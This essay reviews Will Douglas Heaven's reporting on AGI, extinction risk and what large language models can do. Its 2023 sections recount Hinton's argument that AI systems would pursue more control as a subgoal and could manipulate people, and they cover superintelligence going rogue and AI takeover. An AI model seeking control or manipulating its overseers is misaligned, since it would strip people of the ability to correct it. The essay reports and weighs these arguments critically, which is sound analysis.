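# Will Douglas Heaven's reporting on AGI, existential risk and large language models

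## Heaven's background and early reporting, 2020 to 2022

Will Douglas Heaven is the senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology owns. In his features there, he repeatedly examines whether machines will match human intelligence, whether such machines could wipe people out, and what the language models behind today's chatbots can really do.

Heaven trained as a computer scientist. According to the radio program Science Friday, he has a PhD from Imperial College London, worked as chief technology editor at New Scientist, and was founding editor of Future Now, a BBC website about technology and geopolitics. This background matters because several judgments of AI systems in his early articles are his own, not an interviewee's.

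Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition, and much of Heaven's reporting concerns that disagreement. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

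Unlike AGI, large language models (LLMs) already exist. An LLM is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it on vast amounts of text. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* likens the training to a fill-in-the-blank game. The network receives a passage with a word missing, usually the next word, and assigns a probability to each candidate. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more probable. To generate text, the finished model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. This basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true.

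### How AGI got its name

Heaven traces the term to Webmind, a New York dot-com startup where the computer scientist Shane Legg worked around 2000. Its founder, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, hoped to raise a digital mind on the internet. Webmind went bankrupt in 2001, but the two stayed in touch. When Goertzel was compiling a book of essays about AI with broad, human-like abilities, Legg suggested the title *Artificial General Intelligence*. The book came out in 2007. Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008 and in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought.

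Legg wanted a name for the generality that AI systems lacked. In a November 2023 interview, he told Heaven that a detailed definition had seemed unnecessary because he thought of AGI as a field of study, not an artifact, according to CXOToday's *DeepMind Defines Artificial General Intelligence*. That is a reasonable way to name a field, since people can do biology without knowing exactly where it ends. But people soon began to ask when AGI would arrive, and companies began to promise it, even though the term had never included a criterion for deciding when AGI had been achieved.

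The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase before Legg, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, credits the entrepreneur Peter Voss as a coiner alongside Legg and Goertzel. Legg and Goertzel clearly popularized the phrase, through the book and then through an annual conference that Goertzel launched in 2008.

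Mainstream researchers were scornful of AGI. Legg told Heaven that talking about it in the early 2000s put a person on the lunatic fringe, and that conference audiences were still rolling their eyes when DeepMind started. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed too far and wanted to return to its original goal of broadly capable machines. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, heard the new term as "a pejorative", since it implied that everyone else was working on something smaller.

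### The October 2020 feature

By 2020, the fringe pursuit of AGI had funding, and two of the best-known AI laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, spoke openly of it as a goal. That October, MIT Technology Review published Heaven's "Artificial general intelligence: Are we close, and does it even make sense to try?", which examined why an idea that had guided AI research from its earliest days was also the field's most divisive, and whether AGI was the field's ultimate goal or a reckless and misleading dream.

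Heaven contrasted Legg and Goertzel, who supported the goal of building AGI, with two critics. Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, disliked the term because he did not know what it meant. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, compared belief in AGI to belief in magic.

The best part of the feature compares two descriptions of a general intelligence. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. Thore Graepel, a colleague of Legg's at DeepMind, preferred a passage from the novelist Robert Heinlein, which says a human being should be able to plan an invasion, design a building and write a sonnet, among many other things. The lists sound alike, but Heaven pointed out that Heinlein gave the lines to a kind of superman who has lived for centuries. Minsky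 was describing an ordinary person, so two people could agree that AGI meant "human-like" AI and still have very different machines in mind. Pesenti similarly complained that human ability is a strange standard for a system that is supposed to be fully general, since humans cannot do everything either.

Legg offered a more technical distinction, between "one-algorithm" and "one-brain" generality. DeepMind's AlphaZero had only the first kind. It used the same learning algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. But each game needed its own training run from scratch, which produced a separate network, so the network that played chess could not play Go. A person can learn all three games with one brain.

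Heaven called the move from one-algorithm to one-brain AI one of the biggest open challenges in the field. He wrote that a one-brain AI would be a better general-purpose tool, which Legg compared to a multi-tool, but would "still not be a true intelligence". He concluded that researchers who wanted AGI and those who thought the idea was nonsense agreed that AI systems needed to become more general-purpose, and that anyone who wanted AGI would have to pass through that stage first.

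This was a sensible conclusion in 2020, since it separated research that people could carry out from an argument that nobody could settle. But "true intelligence" is no better defined than AGI, and Heaven relies on it at the point where the multi-tool might otherwise count as a success. Possible criteria include common sense and the ability to generalize from a few examples instead of tens of thousands, both named in *AI Talk*, a column that an AI researcher at 3M Health Information Systems wrote in response to the feature. The column also notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 had already learned to do a variety of language tasks from just a few examples, although only after processing an enormous amount of text.

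### GPT-3

Three months before the AGI feature, Heaven wrote about GPT-3 in an article dated July 20, 2020, and titled "OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless". OpenAI had described the model in a research paper in May and was now letting selected people try it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the 1.5 billion of its predecessor, GPT-2. Heaven wrote that the extra size made it the most powerful language model yet and "a big leap forward".

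Heaven gave good examples of what GPT-3 could do. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, had used it to produce songs, short stories, press releases and technical manuals. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and it produced a passable story in Jerome's style about Londoners and Twitter. The web developer Sharif Shameem adapted it to produce HTML, the code behind web pages, and it made a button that looked like a watermelon when asked for one. John Carmack, a pioneer of 3D computer graphics, said he felt "a slight shiver" that GPT-3 could sort of write code.

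Heaven then argued that none of this amounted to intelligence. GPT-3 still produced hateful sexist and racist language, and it made mistakes that, in Heaven's view, showed a total lack of common sense. He thought even its successes read more like cut-and-paste jobs than original writing, and he described the model as a vast scrapbook of internet snippets that it glued together on demand. He attributed its versatility to excellent engineering, "not genuine smarts". Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, also said that week that the hype was excessive and conceded that the model made very silly mistakes.

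Heaven was surely right about the hype, and Sabeti's own post, *GPT-3* (2020), gives a reason for caution that the article does not mention. Sabeti says that he picked the best of several attempts for about two thirds of the examples. He also suggests in the post that full AGI "might not be too far away".

The case for mindlessness is weaker. Heaven grants in the same article that it isn't clear what goes on inside GPT-3, so the comparison to a scrapbook of glued-together snippets is a guess. It also doesn't fit Klingemann's story very well. Jerome died in 1927, so GPT-3 had nothing he wrote about Twitter to copy. It must have picked up something about his style that it could apply to a subject he never knew, though that falls well short of showing that it understood the joke.

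Over the following weeks it became clearer that GPT-3's mistakes were also hard to interpret, because its answers depended on how it was prompted. In August 2020 Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of tests in the same magazine, under the title *GPT-3, Bloviator*, and concluded that the model had a poor grasp of reality. In one test, a thirsty person has stirred a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. This is a striking error about juice, but a language model continues a text in a likely way, and a paragraph that dwells on an odd mixture, a sniff and a blocked nose does resemble the start of a poisoning story. Other users found that the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. When the engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, it answered them seriously with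 more nonsense. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, then added an instruction to the prompt to object to questions that made no sense, and the model caught many of them.

So a bad answer shows that a model failed on that prompt, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability altogether. The enthusiasts had picked their best samples, and the critics had looked for the worst. Together, the samples show that the model was unreliable, which supported Heaven's warning about hype but didn't justify the word "completely" in the headline.

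This article is also in some tension with the October feature. According to the line under the July headline, GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence", yet the feature described a more general-purpose AI as a necessary first step toward AGI. GPT-3 was one trained network that could write a story, a guitar tab or a web page without retraining for each. Within text, that is much closer to one-brain generality than AlphaZero came.

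### Galactica

Two years later, the weakness Heaven had identified in GPT-3 caused a public failure. On November 15, 2022, Meta released Galactica, an LLM for scientists, with an online demo open to anyone, and took the demo down on November 17. Heaven's "Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online" appeared on November 18 and is sharper in tone than his GPT-3 article. He blamed Meta's hubris and wrote that big technology companies had a blind spot about the severe limitations of LLMs, although a large body of research had already documented how such models reproduce prejudice and assert falsehoods as facts.

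Meta had trained Galactica on material that included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), the company promoted it as a system that could summarize the literature, solve math problems, write encyclopedia articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. Meta reported that Galactica completed 68.2 percent of a set of technical equations correctly, compared with 49.0 percent for the GPT-3 of the time. It also reported that Galactica scored 20.4 percent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 8.8 percent for Google's much larger PaLM model.

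When people typed in their own requests, Galactica made up papers and sometimes attributed them to real scientists. It produced an article on the history of bears in space as readily as one on the speed of light. Heaven noted that anyone can tell an article about space bears is fiction but may not notice a false claim about an unfamiliar protein. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, had tried the model on subjects he knew. He found its answers wrong or biased but authoritative in tone, which he considered dangerous. Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, told Heaven that language models capture patterns in strings of words and have no knowledge beyond that.

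The model works by guessing likely text, so training it on scientific writing did not stop it from inventing references. A reference in a paper has a regular form: a few surnames from the field, a year, and a title with the right vocabulary. A model that has learned this form can fill each slot with something likely and produce a convincing reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Better training text makes the invented reference more convincing, but the model still doesn't look the paper up.

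Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that people had been misusing the demo for fun. He had a point, since many of the worst outputs came from users who were trying to provoke them. But a scientist with a sincere question could receive an equally false answer and have no way to tell. Heaven's inference is better supported here than it was with GPT-3, because the outputs are direct evidence that the model could not reliably separate true statements from false ones. They cannot establish Shah's broader claim about knowledge.

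When Heaven wrote his article, he could not have known how little the flaw would slow the technology down. Less than two weeks after Galactica's demo closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also stated falsehoods with confidence, and the public rushed to use it. According to VentureBeat, "hallucination", the usual term for such falsehoods, was not yet mainstream when Galactica failed.

The GPT-3 and Galactica articles reflect what language models could do when they were written. By late 2026, language models write working software, complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove conjectures that had been open for decades. The debate over what to call these abilities has changed less. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on an article which argues that AGI has already arrived. That article tries to answer several objections, including that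 LLMs hallucinate and that they are "stochastic parrots", meaning machines that string words together by probability without grasping their meaning. Heaven raised versions of both objections in 2020 and 2022.

Heaven is only partly the AGI skeptic that later scholars have considered him. He called GPT-3 both a leap forward and mindless in the same article, and he reported seriously on AGI when many researchers still found the subject embarrassing. His doubts are mostly about words like "intelligence" and "general", which people apply to results before anyone has defined them. In later work he kept reporting new results as real but questioned the words much more forcefully, first in a 2024 essay on what "AI" refers to and then in a 2025 argument that belief in AGI has come to resemble a conspiracy theory.

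## 2023: how fear of extinction by AI became mainstream

Heaven had complained in 2020 that GPT-3 lacked common sense. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told him that the later model GPT-4 had begun to show some, and that its progress worried him. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on neural networks. He had just resigned from Google, partly because he was 75 and partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Heaven published an interview with him on May 2, "Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build", and interviewed him again the next day on stage at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference.

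### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton had long assumed that the brain learned better than any computer model. He reversed that view within a few months, largely because of the results achieved with back-propagation, a training method he helped develop in the 1980s. He explained the method on stage, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. Suppose a network must decide whether a picture shows a bird. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with three color values per pixel, enters the network as 30,000 numbers. One layer might detect edges, the next pairs of edges that could be a beak, and a third a beak and an eye in the right positions. Nobody could set all the connections between layers by hand, so developers start with random connection strengths, called weights. When shown a bird, the untrained network gives a useless answer such as 0.5, meaning a 50 percent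 chance that the picture shows one. Back-propagation works backwards from the error to calculate how each weight should change to raise the answer to, say, 0.501. After a great many repetitions, the network can recognize birds.

The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton put the number in the largest language models at a trillion or less. Yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, he said in the interview, as reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023). Hinton concluded that back-propagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He also pointed out that digital networks can share what they learn. If 10,000 copies of a model each study different data, they can average their weight changes, so every copy benefits from all the data. People share knowledge more slowly, as when a physicist teaches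 someone quantum mechanics.

The comparison of connections is weak. It treats a connection in the brain as equivalent to a parameter in a program, which nobody has established, and GPT-4 was trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The point about copying is much stronger, because a digital network is a set of numbers that any suitable computer can run.

Hinton had also given GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, where yellow paint fades to white within a year. He asked what the owner should do to have every room white in two years. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow. Hinton was impressed, since the answer requires some grasp of time and of what fading does. But a single good answer is weak evidence, for the same reason that the hand-picked GPT-3 samples of 2020 were.

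On stage, Heaven repeatedly asked Hinton why smarter AI should be frightening. When a chatbot made him uneasy, Heaven said, he just closed his laptop. Hinton replied that a much smarter system that had learned from every novel and from Machiavelli could manipulate people as easily as a parent manages a two-year-old by offering a choice of peas or cauliflower. He also feared that people could use such systems to sway elections, and he told Heaven that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians.

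Heaven then raised a harder objection, that machines have no motives of their own. Hinton agreed that they lack the drives that evolution gave people, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. But he said developers would let AI systems set subgoals, or intermediate steps toward an assigned goal. Brown quotes him in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* as saying that more control "is a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals". This is the most important step in Hinton's case because it describes how a harmless instruction could lead to a struggle for control even if nobody had built a hostile machine. In 2023 it was still a prediction about systems that did not exist.

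Hinton offered no remedy. Brown notes that more than 27,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but Hinton thought such petitions silly. He said that stopping might be rational, but that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, would prevent it. His one hope was that the two countries would cooperate, because an AI takeover would be bad for both.

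### Sutskever on superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former student of Hinton's, was by then working on the problem that Hinton could not solve. In Heaven's interview with him, published in October 2023 as "Rogue superintelligence and merging with machines", Sutskever said that his priority was no longer the next GPT model. He wanted to work out how to stop a superintelligence from going rogue, and he believed one could arrive within ten years, according to Mollman (2023), in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*.

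Heaven found it hard to picture an intelligence beyond the human kind, which is the only one people have to measure against. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), a translation of the interview, includes Sutskever's answer, which was the example of AlphaGo. This DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to the commentators but proved to be a brilliant idea they had not seen before. Sutskever asked Heaven to imagine insight like that applied to everything.

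Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. In July 2023 Sutskever and a colleague, Jan Leike, announced a team for "superalignment", or aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power and gave it four years. Leike explained that existing methods rely on people to judge whether a system has behaved well, and that people cannot do this reliably once the system is much smarter than they are. Sutskever's ideal was an AI that feels toward people as parents feel toward their children, but this ideal does not include a method for achieving it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

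Heaven remarked that people can say whatever they like about a technology that does not exist, and he reported that critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru had mocked the superalignment announcement. But he observed that Sutskever's wilder ideas sounded less crazy than they would have a year or two earlier. He had investigated that change in June, between the two interviews.

### The 22-word statement and the argument behind it

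At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a California congressman and a former president of Estonia. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, published that June, Heaven asked whether AI had really become more dangerous and why the people who had built it were now warning about it.

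Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Heaven that the statement avoided the phrase "existential risk" because it "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people". It used "extinction" to make clear that it did not mean damage to the economy, although many of its authors worried about other risks too. As the Columbia Journalism Review explained, the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and Hendrycks thought that a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. The list of names is therefore good evidence that many experts were worried, but weaker evidence that they were worried about the same thing.

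Other experts were contemptuous. Yann LeCun of Meta, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, called the fears "preposterously ridiculous". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, said there was no more evidence for the fears than there had been in 1950.

For the argument behind the statement, Heaven turned to Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who had signed it. He dates her paper to 2017 and names only her. It was published as a handbook chapter by Vold and Harris (2021), *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*. In the June feature, Heaven reduces the argument to three premises:

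1. People may build a superintelligence.
2. They may be unable to control it.
3. It may do things that they do not want.

It follows, in his summary, that people could build a machine that acts against their wishes, or even wipes them out, and be unable to stop it.

Three possibilities do not automatically add up to a fourth. A tossed coin may land heads and may land tails, but it cannot do both. The argument avoids this problem if each premise takes the previous ones as given, so that the second is about a superintelligence that already exists and the third about one that nobody controls. Even then the conclusion is only that a disaster is possible. The third premise also covers anything from a minor nuisance to mass death, so the argument needs a further step to reach extinction. The probability of extinction by this route is a product:

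P(built) × P(uncontrolled, if built) × P(acts against people, if uncontrolled) × P(kills everyone, if it acts against people)

Someone who gives each step even odds gets a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6 percent, while someone who gives each step one chance in ten gets 1 in 10,000. Both people accept all three premises, so a government cannot judge from the premises alone how worried to be. Vold concedes much of this, writing that arguments about unprecedented events "must be theoretical in nature" and that estimates of when or how they might happen are subjective. Heaven says that the string of what-ifs makes such futures sound like science fiction. A long chain of conditions lowers the probability by an amount that depends on the odds at each step, which the feature does not examine.

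Heaven also reports that disaster may not require a superintelligence. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy by Critch and Russell, two Berkeley researchers who had signed the statement, sorts risks by whose actions cause the harm, whether those people act together and whether they intend it. Heaven's examples are a popular chatbot that advises millions of people to drop out of college, automated industries that pursue their own harmful economic ends, and states that build superweapons with AI. Hendrycks told him that a system could be disastrous because it was broken rather than all-powerful. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already described ways AI could contribute to existential risk without hypothetical future abilities, for example by affecting the balance of power and information security.

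These cases answer the complaint that the whole fear rests on an imaginary machine. But Heaven calls the Critch and Russell list a taxonomy of existential risks, when its scope is broader. Its full title refers to "societal-scale" risks, and *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that it does not explicitly consider the killing of everyone. Millions of students leaving college would be a serious harm, but it would not kill them. More ordinary causes like this one need more argument to connect them to extinction.

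### Why the fear spread

Heaven notes that hype about AI had led to talk of doom before. After the successes of neural networks in the 2010s, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned of catastrophe, but neither was an AI expert, and many AI experts laughed. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. By 2023 Ng had softened, telling Heaven that he was keeping an open mind and that rapid progress had led scientists to rethink the risks. But his concern was misuse, such as the fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that had briefly unsettled the stock market in May, and he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. *TASRA* cites a video from that year in which Ng and Bengio asked for concrete examples of how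 it could.

The feature offers several explanations for the change in mood. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said that people saw the sudden jump in ability that came with ChatGPT as a sign of more jumps to come. Whittaker thought that because people are used to talking only with other people, a chatbot that talked made it plausible that AI was humanlike and could do much else. Chollet added that existential risk "has always been a good story", and Whittaker compared belief in it to religious fervor.

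Other explanations concern motive. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, suspected that the threat of real regulation had pushed people to take a position. Talk of a distant superintelligence lets a company agree with regulators that AI is dangerous without risking its current business. Chollet said that the leading companies need the public to believe that AGI is coming and that they are the ones building it. He also said that fear makes a product look powerful. In 2025, Heaven himself made a similar charge about AGI and company interests.

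Even if all these explanations for the fear are correct, the danger could still be real. One of them also supports the fear, since an unexpected jump in abilities is a good reason to take further jumps more seriously. Among the signatories, the suggested motives fit Sam Altman of OpenAI but fit Hinton poorly, since he gave up his job at Google, although Heaven mentioned on stage that Hinton had invested in AI companies such as Cohere. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, is a skeptic who calls the debate "an absurd use of our time" in the feature. Companies that sell AI have reasons to play down its dangers as well as to exaggerate them. Burrell says only that she suspects a motive, and the feature includes no documents or inside accounts that confirm it.

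The 22-word statement is a sentence and a list of names, with no argument, which makes it almost entirely an appeal to authority. Motives matter when people are asked to believe something on authority, so Heaven's questions about who benefits are fair. They don't weaken Hinton's reasoning about subgoals, which would be just as good or bad if an anonymous student had written it.

The signatories can also reply that they never had to show that extinction was likely. Governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without proof that either will come, because the losses would be enormous and some of the preparation has to happen in advance. No one would be left to learn from human extinction, so requiring direct evidence of it would rule out any warning. Whittaker's comparison with 1950 is also too strong. In 1950 a machine that could hold a conversation was pure speculation, and by 2023 millions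 of people had used one. That made the first of Vold's premises more credible, but it did much less to support the premises about control and hostile behavior, for which the evidence was still thin. This reply justifies research and precaution, but it doesn't establish how much of either is needed or which other problems should get less attention. Heaven was still answering questions about extinction in September 2026.

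### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Heaven ends the feature with the worry that a focus on extinction could lead people to neglect harms such as discriminatory hiring and misinformation, because budgets and attention are limited. Burrell had told him that talk of extinction was a way to skim over what was already happening. Jecker (2024) also argued that existential risk grabs headlines and diverts attention from immediate threats, including an unfair distribution of AI's risks and benefits.

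*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about existential ones.

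This is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, in which one fear pushes out another. The experiments were large, and Hoes does not seem to have wanted to vindicate the people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding and argues that worries about AI usually add to one another, though it objects to her calling fears of extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. The main limitation is that participants read a few headlines, which is very different from living through months of coverage.

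World leaders were discussing extinction in 2023, but the participants in these experiments cared more about problems closer to home, so it is unclear how mainstream the fear had become. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. As Heaven wrote, the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme, had clearly moved, but people's willingness to discuss extinction doesn't mean that most of them were afraid of it.

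Hoes and Gilardi measured public attention, whereas Heaven's interviewees were mainly worried about policy. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told him that security and safety were becoming the "narrow frame for policy intervention". People can worry about two things at once, but a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it also told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. But in November the British government held an international summit at Bletchley Park that concentrated on the most advanced models, much as Myers West had feared. Neither case can show whether talk of extinction drew policymakers away from present harms, because nobody knows what the two governments would have done without it.

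## 2023 and 2024: what language models can do, and what AI is

Hinton based some of his alarm on GPT-4's answer to a single puzzle about painted rooms. By then OpenAI had published many more results, including high scores on about two dozen high school tests and the US bar exam. In August, Heaven (2023) asked in *Large language models aren't people* what such scores measure when a machine takes the test.

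### Exam scores

Exams use a person's answers to a few questions to judge how they would answer many others. This works with people because examiners can usually assume that a candidate has not memorized the answers and that someone who solves one problem can solve a similar one, but neither assumption is safe for an LLM.

Many past exam papers are online with their answers, so a model may have seen them in training. To guard against this, OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the test questions, and for a medical licensing exam it used questions from behind a paywall. Heaven points out that GPT-4 could still have seen very similar ones. GPT-4's training text stopped in 2021, so the engineer Horace He tested it on older and newer problems from the same coding-competition website. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten from after it. This is a small sample from one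 subject, but it suggests that GPT-4 was recalling answers to the older problems rather than working them out.

Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote his own questions so that GPT-3 was unlikely to have memorized the answers. He and his colleagues adapted Raven's Progressive Matrices, a part of many IQ tests in which people find the pattern in a series of shapes and apply it to a new one. They turned the shapes, colors and positions into numbers, a format Webb had never seen elsewhere. GPT-3 beat a group of undergraduates on some of the team's tests of analogy. But Melanie Mitchell objected that using numbers removes the visual part of the puzzle and so makes it easier for a program. GPT-3 also failed a task that Webb thinks children find easy. After reading a story that hinted at the method, it had to propose a way to move gumballs between two bowls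 using objects such as a cardboard tube. It mostly proposed elaborate schemes that could not work.

Small changes in wording also led to errors. Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, gave GPT-3 a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label. GPT-3 correctly indicated that the bag holds popcorn and that Sam believes it holds chocolate. Kosinski took this as evidence of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, then changed the story so that the bag was transparent in one version and Sam could not read in another. GPT-3 got Sam's beliefs wrong.

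Ullman's variations count against Kosinski's claim, since a model with theory of mind should handle any version of the bag test. Like the failed GPT-3 tests of 2020, though, they don't show that the model lacked the ability altogether. A reader's *Letter to Editor* (2023) took the article to mean that AI is less capable and less scary than many people assert. Some of Heaven's interviewees did think so, but a bad test can just as easily underrate a model.

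Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at Cambridge, suggested borrowing from research on animals. Researchers don't assume that a rat finds its way through a maze as a person would, so they vary one thing at a time until they know what information the rat is using. This is sound advice, but such work can take years. Ullman complained that by the time researchers have shown that one system lacks an ability, someone claims that the next one has it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that the incentives have also worsened. He says that developers increasingly train systems on the benchmarks themselves, or on synthetic data that resembles them, and that the systems then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly. But memorization cannot explain all of the models' results, since models have by now proved conjectures that had no published proof.

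### Why large networks generalize

Ullman told Heaven that he would find it easier to change his mind if someone could show what a model had actually learned. Heaven reported in *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (MIT Technology Review, March 2024) that researchers were far from being able to do so.

The feature opens with Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two researchers at OpenAI who wanted to know how many sums a small language model must see before it can add any two numbers. At first their models memorized the examples and failed on new sums. Researchers would normally stop there, but Burda and Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, showing the models the same examples over and over. When they came back, a model could add pairs of numbers it had not seen before. They called this sudden late success grokking.

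Generalization is a model's ability to handle cases that were not in its training data, and classical statistics has an account of when it fails. Imagine ten points on a chart that roughly follow a rising trend. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. It will miss most of the points slightly but should predict an eleventh fairly well. A curve with ten adjustable numbers,

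y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₉x⁹,

can pass through all ten points exactly. To do so it usually has to swing up and down between them, so it may miss the eleventh point badly. This is overfitting. It implies that as a model gains parameters, its error on new data should first fall and then rise, in a U shape.

In 2018 Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues found that as certain models got bigger, their error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The ten points help explain how this could happen. Only one curve with ten adjustable numbers passes through all of them, and it is usually a wild one. With a thousand adjustable numbers, infinitely many curves do, and some of them are smooth. Belkin thinks that the smoothest curve through the data often generalizes best, and that bigger models are more likely to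 find it. But a bigger model can also produce far wilder curves than a smaller one, so his explanation also requires something in the training to favor the smooth ones.

Alicia Curth, who studies statistics at Cambridge, told Heaven that double descent is an illusion. She and her colleagues argued that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, because an extra parameter sometimes makes a model more complex and sometimes less. If training keeps the thousand-number curve smooth, that curve is in practice simpler than the jagged one with ten. With a better measure of complexity, large models may still follow the old U shape. Belkin and Curth agree that a huge model can end up with a simple pattern, and differ mainly over whether that should surprise a statistician.

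Neither account explains much about language models. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, gave Heaven the example of a model that learns to solve math problems in English, reads some French literature, and can then solve math problems in French. Belkin said his theory had seemed to cover the basics until people built models that could speak 100 languages.

The gap matters for safety because developers cannot calculate in advance what a larger model will be able to do. They have to train it and then test it, as Lauro Langosco of Cambridge told Heaven, and the tests have the weaknesses described above. Grokking also means that a test could find no dangerous ability in a model that is about to acquire one. Researchers found grokking in small models doing arithmetic, and it may not happen in large ones, but nobody can rule it out without a theory.

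### "What is AI?"

In July 2024 Heaven moved from how the technology works to what people mean by "AI". *What is AI?* (2024) begins by defining it as a catchall term for technologies that make computers do things "thought to require intelligence when done by people". This definition is weak because people change their minds about what requires intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender recalls a joke from her college days that AI is whatever computers cannot do yet.

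The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a funding application for a summer research program at Dartmouth College. Several of his colleagues disliked it. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the first checkers program, thought "artificial" sounded phony. Claude Shannon preferred "automata studies", and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell kept calling their own work "complex information processing" for years. McCarthy's term attracted attention and funding, and Heaven treats it as early marketing. It also covered two very different research programs. McCarthy's group hoped to write the rules of reasoning as code. The rival approach, which the application barely mentioned, was to let neural networks learn patterns from data. Today's language models descend from that approach.

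Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have proposed a less flattering name for AI, "mathy math". On their podcast in 2022, they substituted it for "AI" while reading aloud from an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, who argued that machines might learn moral values. Asking how mathy math should be held morally accountable sounds absurd, and for Bender the absurdity exposes a category error. The substitution is a useful check on careless talk, but the same reasoning would mean people can't be held accountable either, because brains run on chemistry and holding chemistry accountable sounds just as absurd. Everyone in the dispute agrees that a language model is math, but they disagree about whether the math does anything like reasoning.

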